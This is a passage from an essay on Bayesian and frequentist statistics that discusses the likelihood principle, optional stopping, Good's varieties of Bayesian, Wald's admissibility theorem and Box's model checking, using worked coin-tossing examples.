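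The theorem assumes that each result of each experiment has a single evidential value, so that equivalence passes along the chain. Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, had argued that this was a missing hypothesis and that frequentists need not grant it. In one of his examples θ is either 1 or 2, and the observed result favours 1. The data have two ancillary features. If θ is 2, the data favour 1 in a quarter of repetitions that share one feature, but in only a sixth of those that share the other. The chain makes conditioning on one feature equivalent to conditioning on the other, but a frequentist has good reason to think they differ.

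So frequentists can consistently avoid the likelihood principle, but they must either deny that conditioning leaves the evidence unchanged or restrict which features they condition on. Peña and Berger know of no restriction that settles every case. Birnbaum himself came to criticize the principle. By 1968 he found it plausible only when the parameter has just two possible values, chosen in advance, and he later referred to "the monster of the likelihood axiom". Greg Gandenberger, in *A New Proof of the Likelihood Principle*, defends the principle with a different derivation but urges caution about using such proofs against frequentist methods. Bjørnstad (2014), in another discussion of Mayo's paper, adds that the principle concerns what the observed data show, so statisticians can accept it and still study how a method performs over repeated use.

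More recently, Vos (2026) objected to the principle itself in *Strong Likelihood Principle*, arguing that a likelihood is a function on a family of probability distributions and that θ only labels the members of the family. On this view, the two plans have different families, so their likelihoods cannot be proportional, just as fifty Canadian dollars don't equal fifty US dollars even though the numbers match. The comparison is less apt for the bent coin, because θ is the coin's success rate under both plans, and the experimenter wants to know about the coin rather than a family of distributions. Vos's objection has more force when two models have only a symbol in common.

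### Testing until the result is significant

The frequentist's strongest argument that the stopping plan matters involves an experimenter who stops when the data look good. Suppose a treatment has no effect, and each measurement of its effect has a bell-shaped error with standard deviation σ. The experimenter recalculates the average after every measurement and stops as soon as it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value below 5% in an ordinary two-sided test.

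A single test at the end rejects the true null hypothesis 5% of the time, which is its Type I error rate. With five equally spaced looks at the data the rate is 14%, with ten it is 19%, and with a hundred it is 37%. With no limit on the number of looks it is 100%. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that the average will eventually be more than any fixed number of standard errors from zero, although this may take a very long time.

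In Mayo's version, the experimenter first meets the condition for stopping after 169 measurements. According to the likelihood principle, the resulting average is the same evidence as an identical average from someone who had planned to take 169 measurements. Cox considered an example like this "enough to refute the strong likelihood principle".

Bayesians agree that the reported p-value is misleading, but they blame the p-value itself rather than the experimenter's plan for when to stop. Consider a Bayesian who gives probability one half to "no effect" and spreads the other half over possible effects in a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. Suppose the experimenter stops after 169 measurements, when the average is exactly 1.96 standard errors from zero and the reported p-value is 0.05. This Bayesian's probability of no effect has then risen to 0.66.

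In "Reasoning to a foregone conclusion" (1996), the statisticians Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld examined whether a Bayesian can design an experiment that is certain to raise the probability of a chosen hypothesis. Ordinarily this is impossible, because a person's present probability is the average of the posterior probabilities they might end up with, weighted by how probable they think each is. An average cannot be lower than all the values that go into it.

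For the coin we can calculate how often a Bayesian will be misled. Take the statistician who gives half the prior to a fair coin and spreads the rest evenly. Suppose that, if the coin is not fair, she gives the next toss a probability q of success. A success then multiplies the Bayes factor against the fair coin by q/0.5, and a failure multiplies it by (1−q)/0.5. If the coin is in fact fair, the average multiplier is

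½ × 2q + ½ × 2(1−q) = 1.

The Bayes factor therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1, makes only fair bets, and so has at most a 1 in 19 chance of ever reaching £19. The statistician's probability that the coin is fair drops to 5% only when the Bayes factor reaches 19. So if the coin is fair, the chance that this ever happens is at most 5.3%, whenever she chooses to stop.

The protection depends on giving the fair coin some prior probability. A statistician with a uniform prior gives an exactly fair coin a probability of 0. If the coin is exactly fair and she tosses until she is 95% sure that θ exceeds one half, she will eventually reach that level of certainty. She can reply that, if her prior is right, she will be correct at least 95% of the times she stops. That will not satisfy a frequentist who thinks the coin may well be fair and wants a guarantee for each value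 of θ.

Kadane and colleagues also showed that the guarantee can fail when probability is not countably additive. Suppose Ann thinks a number is equally likely to have come from de Finetti's infinite lottery, in which every whole number has probability 0, or from a machine that produces 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. Any number she sees had a positive probability under the machine and probability 0 under the lottery, so she will become certain that it came from the machine, and she knows this before she looks. De Finetti's followers allow such lotteries, so they cannot use the Bayesian reply without qualification.

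A flat prior over an infinite range raises the same difficulty, because its total is infinite and one cannot average over it. If the Bayesian in the treatment example widens the bell curve from σ to 10σ, the probability of no effect after the same 169 measurements rises from 0.66 to 0.95, and at 1,000σ it is 0.9995. As the curve flattens further, the probability approaches 1 whatever the data are. If she instead uses a flat prior for the effect and gives no special weight to zero, her 95% credible interval is the same as the ordinary confidence interval. An experimenter who samples until that interval excludes zero is certain to succeed, even if the effect is zero. With a prior that sums to one, 95% credible intervals would contain the true effect 95% of the time on average over the prior, even under this stopping rule.

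### When the prior depends on the plan

Two plans give the same posterior only if they start from the same prior, and some Bayesians choose priors by rules that take the plan into account. Jeffreys' rule, which makes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, is one. Each toss contributes information of 1/(θ(1−θ)). The 12-toss plan multiplies this by 12 for every θ, so the prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2) as before. The three-failure plan has an expected length of 3/(1−θ) tosses, which gives a total of 3/(θ(1−θ)²) and a prior proportional to

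θ^(−1/2)(1−θ)^(−1).

This prior favours high success rates, because a coin that seldom fails gives the experimenter more tosses. It integrates to infinity, but the posterior is a proper distribution.

| Plan | Posterior from Jeffreys' rule | Posterior mean | Probability that θ > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 12 tosses | Beta(9.5, 3.5) | 0.731 | 0.961 |
| Stop at the third failure | Beta(9.5, 3) | 0.760 | 0.975 |

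The gap is small, but someone who follows the rule violates the likelihood principle. Peña and Berger list both reference priors and p-values as methods that do the same. Berger has defended the practice, arguing that objectivity needs a frame of reference that includes the goal of the analysis. Mayo and Cox thought this a serious drawback in a theory. In a passage that Mayo reproduces in a post on *Dennis Lindley's "Philosophy of Statistics"*, they complain that reference priors match good frequentist results only by violating the principles the theory started from.

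The subjective interpretation contributes only a reason to keep the prior fixed when the stopping plan changes. If a prior is Ann's opinion about the coin, deciding to wait for a third failure should not change it, because she learns nothing about the coin from that decision. The interpretation does not by itself make p-values wrong, since before the first toss Ann can agree that a fair coin has a 7.3% chance of giving nine or more successes in 12 tosses. And she is obliged to ignore the plan only if she conditionalises when the data arrive.

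The plan does not matter when we condition on the data and keep the prior the same, and this does not require degrees of belief. Suppose the chances of heads for the factory's coins follow a Beta(10, 10) distribution, and an inspector tosses each coin until its third tail. Among the coins whose third tail comes on the twelfth toss, 86% favour heads. The share is the same among coins that give 9 heads when the inspector plans exactly 12 tosses. Every number here is a frequency, so a frequentist can accept the result. Evans (2014) notes in his reply to Mayo that, for anyone with a proper prior, a form of the likelihood principle follows from conditional probability.

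### A trial that could have stopped early

Clinical trials often include an interim analysis, after which the researchers may stop if the treatment already looks effective. According to a 2024 review for doctors in *The Lancet*, the stopping rule does not affect a Bayesian posterior. In December 2025, Kristensen and Parner examined this claim by simulating a trial in which the true effect was 2. Investigator A planned to take ten measurements. Investigator B planned to take five, then five more unless the first five averaged more than 1. The first five averaged 0.77, so B continued, and both investigators finished with the same ten measurements, which averaged 0.88.

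If B is a frequentist, B has to correct for the stopping rule. Trials are more likely to continue when their first average is low, so the final averages of those that continue tend to be too low. A standard correction raises B's estimate to 1.2. If both investigators are Bayesians with the same bell-shaped prior, with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, both estimate 0.89.

Kristensen and Parner then give the threshold a prior too, and allow it to depend on the effect. In their illustration the threshold is the true effect minus 0.5, give or take about 0.1. B's posterior mean is now 1.62, while A's is still 0.89. B continued, which under this prior implies that the threshold was above 0.77 and so the effect is probably above about 1.27.

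The calculation is correct, but it relies on the extreme assumption that whoever set the threshold already knew the effect to within about 0.1, in which case there was little need for a trial. B's calculation also averages over possible thresholds, although B chose the threshold and knows that it was 1. Conditioning on that value under the same prior gives an estimate of about 1.48. The decision to continue then adds no information, because the threshold and the first five measurements determine it.

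The interim look itself does not change the posterior, but believing that the design reflects knowledge about the treatment does. That belief is sometimes reasonable. Experienced clinicians, for example, may set a demanding threshold for stopping because they expect a large effect. Kristensen and Parner suggest asking experts both what effect they expect and what observed effect would lead them to stop halfway, to find out whether the two answers are related.

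## What does calling oneself a Bayesian commit a statistician to?

In a 1971 letter to *The American Statistician*, *46656 Varieties of Bayesians*, I. J. Good complained that some people who attacked or defended the Bayesian position assumed there was only one. He thought all Bayesians believe that a hypothesis can usually have a probability, and that they all try to keep their judgements consistent with one another. He then listed eleven questions, or "facets", on which they differ.

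Four facets allow two answers, six allow three and one allows four, so the number of possible combinations is

2⁴ × 3⁶ × 4 = 46,656.

I. J. Good counted 46,656 varieties of Bayesian. He pointed out that this was more than the number of professional statisticians, so some varieties must have no members. He would have called the variety infinite if he had not allowed only a few answers to some questions of degree.

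One facet is precision. A Bayesian may insist on exact probabilities or make only rough comparisons, like the person who buys a ticket on heads at 60p or less and sells it at 80p or more. Good also allowed for people who think in rough comparisons but calculate with exact numbers for simplicity. Another facet is how far to insist on Bayesian procedures. Some Bayesians recommend them for every application, some use other methods as long as they see no conflict with the axioms, and some use other methods only after finding a rough Bayesian justification for them. Bayesians may bring in utilities from the start, introduce them separately from probabilities, or avoid them altogether. They may assume that physical probabilities exist, deny it, or use them as if they existed without any philosophical commitment.

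Good's own code was abcbcbccaca, with one letter for each facet. One of the letters means that he used physical probabilities without committing himself to them. He also tried to classify Thomas Bayes, the eighteenth-century English minister for whom the theorem is named. Bayes had written so little that Good left five of the eleven places blank and put a question mark against physical probabilities.

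The facets are largely independent of one another. A statistician might deny physical probabilities, regard subjective probabilities as primary, bring in utilities from the start and recommend formal Bayesian procedures for everything. Those are strict positions on four facets, but the other seven still allow 432 varieties of Bayesian.

### Six possible commitments

Most arguments about Bayesianism concern a shorter list of commitments. The views of eight well-known Bayesians show how widely people differ over which ones to accept. They are de Finetti, Savage, Jeffreys, Jaynes, Good, Berger and Gelman, all mentioned earlier, and Dennis Lindley, a British statistician who defended one of the strictest versions of Bayesianism.

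All eight allow unknown parameters to have probabilities, although for de Finetti a probability for θ is an opinion about a long run of tosses. They differ more over hypotheses. Jeffreys gave exact hypotheses, such as "the coin is fair", half the prior probability. With a prior of that kind, the probability that the coin is fair is 0.41 after 9 successes in 12 tosses. In *Rejoinder* (2008), Gelman rejects methods that give positive probability to exact values that could never be true in his field. In *Bayesian inference is not what you think it is!* (2025), he gives the example of a study of how often New York police stopped people of different ethnic groups. He and his colleagues estimated each rate and looked at how it varied with the type of crime and the part of the city, rather than calculating the probability that the rates were equal. If someone has visibly bent a coin, Gelman's approach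 seems better than Jeffreys', since nobody needs data to doubt that the coin is exactly fair.

A stronger commitment is to give every unknown a distribution and to make inferences only by conditioning on the data. In a summary reproduced in *Dennis Lindley's "Philosophy of Statistics"*, Lindley requires that probability measure all uncertainty, about parameters as well as data, and that inference follow the rules of probability. *A Bayesian Decalogue*, by Wagenmakers and Dablander, offers ten similar commandments, including to put a prior on anything uncertain, to condition on what is known and to average over what is unknown. Because the first commandment is never to assert absolutely, they say only that a Bayesian is "likely to subscribe" to the list. None of the ten mentions utilities or physical probability.

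Berger mostly agrees with Lindley, but some of his priors do not sum to 1 and some depend on the experimenter's plan, so his posteriors do not always come from one fixed opinion. Gelman conditions within a model, but in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* he and the statistician Cosma Shalizi also defend checking the model against the data and replacing it.

Outsiders most often associate the name "Bayesian" with the view that a probability is a degree of belief. De Finetti, Savage and Lindley held that each probability belongs to a particular person. Jeffreys and Jaynes held that a probability measures how strongly a body of information supports a claim, so two people with the same information should have the same probability. Good was not sure that such impersonal probabilities exist, but thought it healthy to treat one's own probabilities as estimates of them. Berger called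 himself a complete subjectivist about reasoning, but prefers formal priors for many public reports.

Commenting on Lindley's paper, Gelman said that his prior sometimes approximates his rational degree of belief and sometimes does not. He compared it to the price a business sets for a new product. Ideally the business would collect data and work out the best price, but often it relies on guesses and rules of thumb. A prior chosen that way is a "soft constraint" that keeps the model away from values the statistician doesn't want to consider.

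A Bayesian does not have to deny that physical probabilities exist, although de Finetti and Jaynes both did. Jaynes thought that people who located probabilities in coins were mistaking their own state of knowledge for a property of the coin. But Lewis's Principal Principle, which ties belief to chance, applies only if chances exist, and Gelman lists physical probabilities among the ordinary applications of the mathematics.

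Savage derived probabilities and utilities together from preferences, and so was committed to maximising expected utility. Lindley thought inference is valuable only if someone can use it, so he extended it to decisions. Good accepted maximising expected utility but wanted to include the time and effort of thinking, which can justify a rough prior or a quick non-Bayesian method when a full analysis is not worth the trouble. Jeffreys avoided utilities. Gelman considers them relevant to decisions but not to statistical inference.

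Stephen Senn's *You May Believe You Are a Bayesian But You Are Probably Wrong* (2011) describes how the statistician George Barnard divided statistics into four schools. Barnard classified them by whether their purpose is inference or decision, and by whether they use direct probability (the probability of data given a hypothesis) or inverse probability (the probability of a hypothesis given data). Fisher used direct probability for inference, while Neyman and Egon Pearson used it for decisions. Jeffreys used inverse probability for inference, while others, such as Ramsey, de Finetti, Savage and Lindley, used it for decisions. Barnard called only this last group "Bayesian", which excluded Jeffreys.

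Bayesians disagree about whether they must give up all other methods. Lindley came close to saying that they must. He denied that a Bayesian merely adds a prior to the frequentist approach, and said that accepting the full Bayesian view brings "a drastic change in the way that you think about statistical methods". I. J. Good was happy to compromise. Gelman says that he uses non-Bayesian methods all the time, and cites a 1993 paper of his that contains a great deal of statistics but nothing Bayesian.

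| Possible commitment | Accept it | Reject or qualify it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and hypotheses can have probabilities | All eight, for parameters | Gelman avoids probabilities of hypotheses |
| Every unknown gets a distribution, and inference is by conditioning | De Finetti, Savage, Lindley, Jaynes | Good allows rough comparisons and other methods; Jeffreys and Berger use some priors that depend on the plan; Gelman conditions only within a model |
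| Probability is a person's degree of belief | De Finetti, Savage, Lindley; Berger as a philosophy | Jeffreys and Jaynes tie it to information; Good is in between; Gelman treats belief as one use of probability |
| Physical probability does not exist | De Finetti, Jaynes | Good takes no position; Gelman allows it |
| Decisions should maximise expected utility | De Finetti, Savage, Lindley; Good, with an allowance for the cost of thinking | Jeffreys avoided utilities; Gelman keeps them out of inference |
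| Only Bayesian methods are acceptable | Lindley, nearly | Good, Berger, Gelman |

The commitment about parameters is the only one in the table that all eight support. It also separates them from von Mises, who would give a parameter a probability only if it came from a population with known frequencies.

### Defining Bayesian inference by its aim

The statistician Larry Wasserman defines each school by its aim. For him, Bayesian inference is "the analysis of subjective beliefs" and carries no guarantee about frequencies, while frequentist inference produces procedures that have such guarantees and does not try to represent anyone's beliefs. He illustrates why he thinks the difference matters in a dialogue quoted in *Bayesian Flame*. A physicist complains that later measurements have found the truth inside only 3% of his thousands of 95% intervals, and his Bayesian statistician replies, "I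 guaranteed coherence not coverage!"

Gelman accepted Wasserman's definition of frequentist inference but not his definition of Bayesian inference. In *Against overly restrictive definitions* (2014), he argued that his priors are no more subjective than the bell curves and logistic regressions that fill frequentist textbooks. He compared Wasserman's definition to defining frequentist statistics as the analysis of simple random samples, when frequentists analyse many other kinds of data. Wasserman answered that he had been simplifying, and that by "subjective" he meant only "not a frequency". This makes the definition easier to defend, but it would still exclude the inspector in the bent-coin factory, whose prior and posterior are both frequencies.

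Gelman had also questioned the coverage guarantee in the 2008 rejoinder, where he observed that physicists' past 95% intervals for the constants of nature had contained the true values less than 95% of the time. The mathematics was sound, but the measurements had systematic errors that the models left out. He expected that Bayesian intervals would have done no better. Coverage, like coherence, holds only under a method's assumptions, so Pennypacker's intervals could have failed whether they were Bayesian or frequentist.

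Mayo objects to Wasserman's description of frequentism, though both take the frequentist side. In *Comments on Wasserman's "what is Bayesian/frequentist inference?"* (2012), she urges frequentists not to describe their goal simply as constructing procedures with frequency guarantees. She argues that a test's error rates matter in science because they help to show how severely the test has probed a particular claim.

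### Defining it by a joint distribution

Gelman instead defines Bayesian statistics by what the statistician calculates. In *What is a Bayesian?* (2012), he accepted "using inference from the posterior distribution" as a definition, wherever the prior came from. A reader replied by citing the statistician Bradley Efron's remark that using Bayes' rule does not make someone a Bayesian. Fisher and Neyman would have used it too, given a known prior.

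In a later post, *I don't like the Wikipedia definition of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman objects to the entry's basing Bayesian statistics on degrees of belief. He proposes defining it instead as drawing inferences and predictions from a joint probability distribution over the parameters, the observed data, and any hidden or future quantities. He prefers Merriam-Webster's entry, which describes methods that assign probabilities to events or parameters and revise them with Bayes' theorem.

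For the bent coin, the joint distribution covers θ, the number of successes in 12 tosses and the result of the thirteenth toss. With a uniform prior, the joint density of θ and 9 successes is 220 θ⁹(1−θ)³. Its integral over θ is 1/13, the probability of 9 successes. Dividing the density by 1/13 gives the posterior,

2860 θ⁹(1−θ)³.

Multiplying the joint density by θ accounts for a success on the thirteenth toss. The integral is then 5/91, and dividing that by 1/13 gives a probability of 5/7 for the next success. Every answer comes from the same distribution by adding up or dividing, and the calculation is the same whether the uniform prior is an opinion, a frequency or a convenient assumption.

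Mayo objects to wide definitions of "Bayesian" because, if using conditional probability is enough to make an analysis Bayesian, then any use of probability theory is Bayesian and the word distinguishes nothing. Gelman's definition is narrower than that, since a frequentist analysis of the 12 tosses has no distribution for θ. But it does include the mammogram calculation, which Matloff called entirely frequentist. I think the definition works well for classifying analyses and poorly for classifying people. A frequentist who calculates 9.2% for the mammogram has done a calculation that Gelman would call Bayesian, but has not agreed to do the same when there is no prevalence to look up.

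Gelman admits that he uses the name "Bayesian" partly for marketing. When Mayo suggested that he find another, he replied that he had never liked it, but that Bayesians read his articles while non-Bayesians ignored them. In the later discussion he called the word "a powerful brand name", and recalled that he had considered titles such as "Data analysis using full probability models" for the textbook that became *Bayesian Data Analysis*. Goldstein complains that the word "objective" leads customers to expect more than the method delivers. The same complaint could apply to Gelman's use of "Bayesian" if readers take the name to imply a commitment to coherence.

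### The probability of a single location

Someone who drops degree of belief from the definition still has to explain probabilities for things that happen once. A reader of Gelman's post on the Wikipedia entry asked what else a probability could mean for the location of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370, which disappeared in 2014. The aircraft is in one place and its location does not vary over repeated trials, so "there is a 70% probability that it lies in this area" does not seem to describe a frequency. The same goes for a coin that someone bent this morning.

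Another reader had argued that a parameter with a single value cannot have a frequentist probability. Gelman replied that probability is a branch of mathematics with many applications, including beliefs, bets, long-run frequencies, physical probabilities and models that yield useful inferences. He compared calling Bayesian probabilities subjective to saying that addition is inherently about apples.

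This is a good answer to the question of what probability theory is about, but someone deciding where to send a search ship also needs to know what the 70% is 70% of. In the same way, a mathematician can prove that 2 + 3 = 5 without mentioning apples, but a shopkeeper who reports "five" has to know whether it is five apples or five crates. One participant in the discussion suggested reading the 70% as a result relative to a model, like the predicted position of a planet in Newtonian mechanics. That does not settle what the 70% means, because an astronomer can compare a predicted position with the sky, but finding the aircraft inside the area would not show that 70% was a better number than 40%.

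Gelman (2020) does give the number a meaning. He says the true prior is the distribution of parameter values across all the problems to which the statistician would fit the model. Nobody knows this distribution, but he believes that it exists and that the statistician's prior approximates it. A probability for a single case is then a frequency in a set of similar cases, just as a physician's 9.2% for one patient is a frequency among similar patients.

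It can be hard to decide which cases belong to the set. One reader gave the example of a chemist testing drinking water for lead. The prior might cover 10,000 water suppliers across the country, but the supplier being tested might have ancient pipes, or be ten years old and have no lead at all. Gelman agreed that it would not make sense to choose the prior for a particular problem by considering every problem to which the method might apply. He considers himself a frequentist when he studies a procedure and a Bayesian when he analyses data. Hennig, whose paper had prompted the post, was unwilling to say that the true prior exists, because the claim would be very hard to make precise or to check. He would only imagine such a distribution for the analysis.

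So a statistician can adopt Gelman's definition without deciding what probability means in general, but has to decide what it means in each application. A reported 70% chance for the aircraft can guide the ship only if it is somebody's reasonable confidence or a frequency in some set of searches that somebody has described. Gelman allows both, so his position is consistent.

### Four combinations

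In the same discussion, Hennig argued that "Bayesian versus frequentist" is the wrong contrast, because "frequentist" refers to an interpretation of probability and "Bayesian" to a way of reasoning. He calls this way of reasoning inverse probability logic, in which the statistician assigns probabilities to parameters and revises them. Its opposite is compatibility logic, used in tests and confidence intervals, in which the statistician asks whether the data are compatible with a parameter value. Either interpretation of probability can accompany either way of reasoning.

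Neyman and Lindley represent the two familiar combinations of an interpretation of probability with a method of inference. Neyman interpreted probability as frequency and judged an interval procedure by its coverage, while Lindley interpreted it as personal belief and would report the posterior.

The factory inspector uses Bayesian inference while interpreting probabilities as frequencies, since the prior and the posterior both describe shares of the factory's coins. Gelman treats the prior as a distribution over problems, which extends this combination to cases where the population is less well defined.

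The remaining combination, degrees of belief with frequentist inference, is rare but possible. Suppose Ann, who thinks of probability as her own confidence, has to write a rule for a mint's inspectors, who have different opinions about coins and no time to discuss them. She tells them to reject a coin if 12 tosses give at most 2 heads or at least 10. A fair coin has a 158/4096, or 3.9%, probability of being rejected. To Ann, 3.9% is her confidence that an inspector will reject a particular fair coin. She chose the rule for how it would perform over repeated use, and it gives no probability to θ. Savage originally set out to justify frequentist techniques in general from personal probabilities. He gave this up, but Good's classification still allows for people who use such techniques when they see no conflict with the axioms. Hennig thinks that compatibility logic could be combined with degrees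 of belief, but that people who hold that interpretation show little interest in doing so.

In a 2008 paper, Gelman says that Bayesian statistics is about making probability statements and frequentist statistics is about evaluating them, so one analysis can belong to both schools. He has also argued that statisticians do better to choose from both sides of the standard contrast between the schools than to adopt everything on one side.

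### Wald's theorem

In the 1940s Abraham Wald gave frequentists their own reason to use Bayesian calculations. He compared procedures by their risk, the average loss over repeated samples, calculated separately for each value of the parameter. A procedure is inadmissible if another procedure's risk is never higher and is lower for at least one value. A frequentist who cares about this loss has no reason to use an inadmissible procedure.

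Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 0.25 or 0.75, and a statistician has to say which after 12 tosses, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If she answers 0.75 whenever there are at least 7 heads, she is wrong 1.4% of the time when the true chance is 0.25 and 5.4% of the time when it is 0.75. A colleague who answers 0.75 whenever there are at least 4 heads in the first 6 tosses is wrong 3.8% and 16.9% of the time, respectively. The colleague's rule is inadmissible because hers has a lower expected loss whichever value is true.

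If a frequentist has to keep the probability of answering 0.75 when the truth is 0.25 below one in a thousand, she needs a threshold of 9 heads. This lowers that error rate to 0.04% but raises the rate of the opposite error, answering 0.25 when the truth is 0.75, to 35%. A Bayesian would choose the same threshold if she counted both mistakes as equally bad and started with odds against 0.75 of between 81 to 1 and 729 to 1. Those limits come from the data, since nine heads in 12 tosses are 3⁶, or 729, times as probable if the chance is 0.75 as they are if it is 0.25, and eight heads are 81 times as probable.

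A frequentist who sets a test's threshold from an error rate need not believe that one value is 100 times as probable as the other, even if a Bayesian who believed this and assigned equal losses to the two mistakes would use the same threshold. So would someone who thought the values equally probable but assigned 100 times as much loss to wrongly rejecting the first as to wrongly rejecting the second. The rule fixes only the product of the prior odds and the relative loss, so nobody can infer a person's beliefs from it alone.

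A Bayes procedure minimises average risk for some prior distribution. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) shows that, under what he calls weak conditions, for every procedure that is not Bayes there is a Bayes procedure with equal or lower risk at every value of the parameter.

When the parameter has only two possible values, a graph shows why every admissible rule minimizes a weighted sum of error rates. Each rule is a point whose coordinates are its two error rates. A statistician can also choose between two rules at random, which reaches every point on the line between them, so the points fill a convex region. The admissible rules lie along its lower left edge. Through any point on that edge, one can draw a straight line that leaves the whole region on one side. The slope of the line gives a pair of weights, and no rule has a smaller weighted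 sum of error rates than the rule at that point. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights satisfy the probability axioms and can serve as a prior, even though they come from the slope of a line and not from anyone's beliefs.

With infinitely many values the theorem needs more assumptions, and *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) describes the usual ones as strong. They require, roughly, that ranges be finite and include their end points, and that quantities vary continuously. Without them some admissible procedures are not Bayes procedures. For example, suppose an instrument with a bell-shaped error gives a single reading x of a quantity that could be any number, and the loss is the squared error. Using x as the estimate is admissible, but no prior that sums to 1 has x as its posterior mean for every x. A flat prior does, but its total is infinite. The 2021 paper restores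 the correspondence between admissible and Bayes procedures by allowing priors that give some values infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number.

Wald's theorem doesn't prove that everyone should be a Bayesian, though Bayesians sometimes cite it as if it did. Even a rule that answers 0.75 whatever the data is a Bayes procedure, for someone who was certain of 0.75 from the start, and it is admissible because it is never wrong when the chance is 0.75. The theorem doesn't determine which prior to use, and a frequentist can choose a rule without reference to belief, for example by minimising the worst-case risk. In the example, that means answering 0.75 for 7 heads or more, 0.25 for 5 or fewer, and tossing a fair coin to decide when there are exactly 6, which makes both error rates 3.4%. Equal prior weights lead to the same rule, but the frequentist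 chose it for its worst-case risk.

In 2000 Lindley described, with disapproval, people who use a prior to construct a procedure, evaluate the procedure by frequentist standards, and then ignore the prior that led them to it. He denied that this is all Bayesian statistics amounts to, and Mayo, a frequentist, agreed with him that the difference between the schools can be drastic.

### Senn's argument

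Senn argues that very few people who call themselves Bayesians do what strict Bayesianism requires. He admires de Finetti's theory, calling it "extremely beautiful and seductive" in a passage quoted in *I think I'm a Bayesian. Am I wrong?*, but thinks it impossible to apply.

Senn's main reason is that the theory does not allow a statistician to go "back to the drawing board". Each time a person conditionalises on evidence, they rule out the possibilities that did not occur and rescale the probabilities of the rest. If a result makes a statistician want a different prior, then the prior was wrong all along, and would have been wrong even if the data had raised no suspicion. Most Bayesians find this intolerable, and Senn thinks their ways around it use informal judgement to rescue the formal system. He objects to calling the system perfect when it needs rescuing, not to informal judgement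 itself.

He also finds it odd that a statistician who elicits a client's prior should then refuse to let the client do the reasoning. Mathematically, the statistician could just as well show the client the data, ask for a posterior, and work backwards to the prior. For example, an engineer who sees 9 successes in 12 trials and then describes her opinion of θ as Beta(19, 13) must have started, if she is coherent, with Beta(10, 10). If she says Beta(10, 2), she could not have started from any prior, since the three failures alone should have made the second number larger than 3. The usual reason for trusting the prior instead is that people are better at stating opinions than at revising them, but that is a claim about psychology, and coherence does not imply it.

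Senn's example from practice is a 2005 paper by Lambert and colleagues on meta-analysis, the combination of results from several trials. They compared thirteen priors for how much a treatment's effect varies between trials. They begin by mentioning the philosophical advantages of the Bayesian approach, but Senn argues that none of the thirteen priors could express what they believed. For instance, none of the priors depended on the size of the effect, although a large effect is likely to vary more. He proposes two tests for anyone who claims to be a Bayesian in de Finetti's sense. Their method must work with only one trial, using opinion in place of the missing data about variation, and no possible result may make them want to change their prior.

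I think Senn's best point is in an earlier paper, *Comment on Article by Gelman* (2008). The subjective theory explains how a coherent person can stay coherent, but it doesn't usefully explain how anyone becomes coherent. Someone with inconsistent opinions has to replace some of them. If that is permissible once, it is hard to see why it should ever be forbidden. But a person who may replace opinions at any time can also go back on bets, which makes the argument from sure losses much weaker.

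Mayo (2012), in *How Can We Cultivate Senn's Ability?*, endorsed the complaint that people do something other than a subjective Bayesian analysis and then credit the Bayesian ideal with the results. Gelman, in *Philosophy of Bayesian statistics* (2012), agreed that de Finetti's approach is impossible but wanted Senn to also consider what present-day Bayesians, including Gelman himself, actually do. Gelman's priors summarise scientific knowledge approximately, as a regression equation approximates a relationship, and he is open to finding them wrong.

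Gelman's reply succeeds, because Senn's tests do not apply to someone who never claimed to be coherent in de Finetti's sense. But Gelman then cannot rely on the arguments from bets and preferences. They support only the strict position, in which probabilities express what a person believes and a prior stays fixed until conditionalisation changes it. Gelman accepts this. He agrees with Senn that it would be rash to use those foundations to justify Bayesian methods, so he has to defend his methods by how well they work. A statistician who uses a Beta(2, 2) prior only to steady an estimate from three tosses is in the same position. Ann's certain loss of £1 to the bookmaker is no argument for that prior, because nobody used it to price a bet.

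## Can a Bayesian test the model and control error rates?

Suppose the bent coin gave its nine successes in a row and then its three failures. Many people would wonder whether the coin, or the way of tossing it, changed after the ninth toss. But a statistician with a uniform prior and the usual model gets the posterior Beta(10, 4), as for any other order of the same results. Every hypothesis in the analysis is a value of θ, and under each value the tosses are independent and share one success rate, so the posterior gives no probability to a change.

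Conditioning redistributes probability among the hypotheses on the statistician's list. Their total probability is always 1, so no data can lower the probability of the list as a whole. If Ann considers only success rates of 0.25 and 0.75, equally probable, and then sees 600 heads in 1,200 tosses, she will still give each rate a probability of one half, because both make this result equally probable. Her posterior doesn't show that both rates fit the data very badly, even though 600 heads is 20 standard deviations from the number expected under either one.

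She could add "something else" to the list of hypotheses. To update its probability, though, she would need the probability of 600 heads if something else is true, which depends on what the something else is. Gelman and Shalizi point out that even if she could calculate that probability, the extra hypothesis would generally change the other posterior probabilities by a lot.

### Estimation and criticism

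The statistician George Box thought that scientists alternate between two kinds of inference. In estimation they take a model for granted and work out its parameters, and in criticism they ask whether the model is any good. In *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), he gave each task its own part of the joint distribution of the data y and the parameter:

p(y, θ) = p(θ | y) × p(y).

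The first factor is the posterior, which is used for estimation. The second is the predictive distribution, which gives the probability, averaged over the prior, of each possible data set before anyone has seen the data. Observing a data set that is very improbable under this distribution casts doubt on the model, including the prior.

If the coin had landed heads 12 times out of 12, the predictive probability of that result under the sceptic's Beta(10, 10) prior would have been 0.2%, which would cast doubt on either the prior or the assumption of independent tosses. The sceptic's posterior, Beta(22, 10), would not reveal this problem.

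Box (1982) wrote that Bayes "completely solves the problem of estimation" and can help compare two or more models. But he held that the most important part of model criticism needs a frequentist justification, because Bayesian conclusions are conditional on the model. In *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, Bailey and Box (1980) wrote that the posterior is appropriate only once the predictive distribution has failed to discredit the model.

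Box's check is of little use when the prior is vague. The uniform prior gives every count from 0 to 12 heads the same predictive probability, 1/13, so no count can be evidence against it. A flat prior over an infinite range has no predictive distribution, because its total is infinite.

### Simulating from the fitted model

Gelman and Shalizi prefer to check a model after fitting it, with what statisticians call a posterior predictive check. For the coin that gave nine successes and then three failures, the steps are:

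1. Draw a value of θ from the posterior, Beta(10, 4).
2. Simulate 12 tosses of a coin with that success rate.
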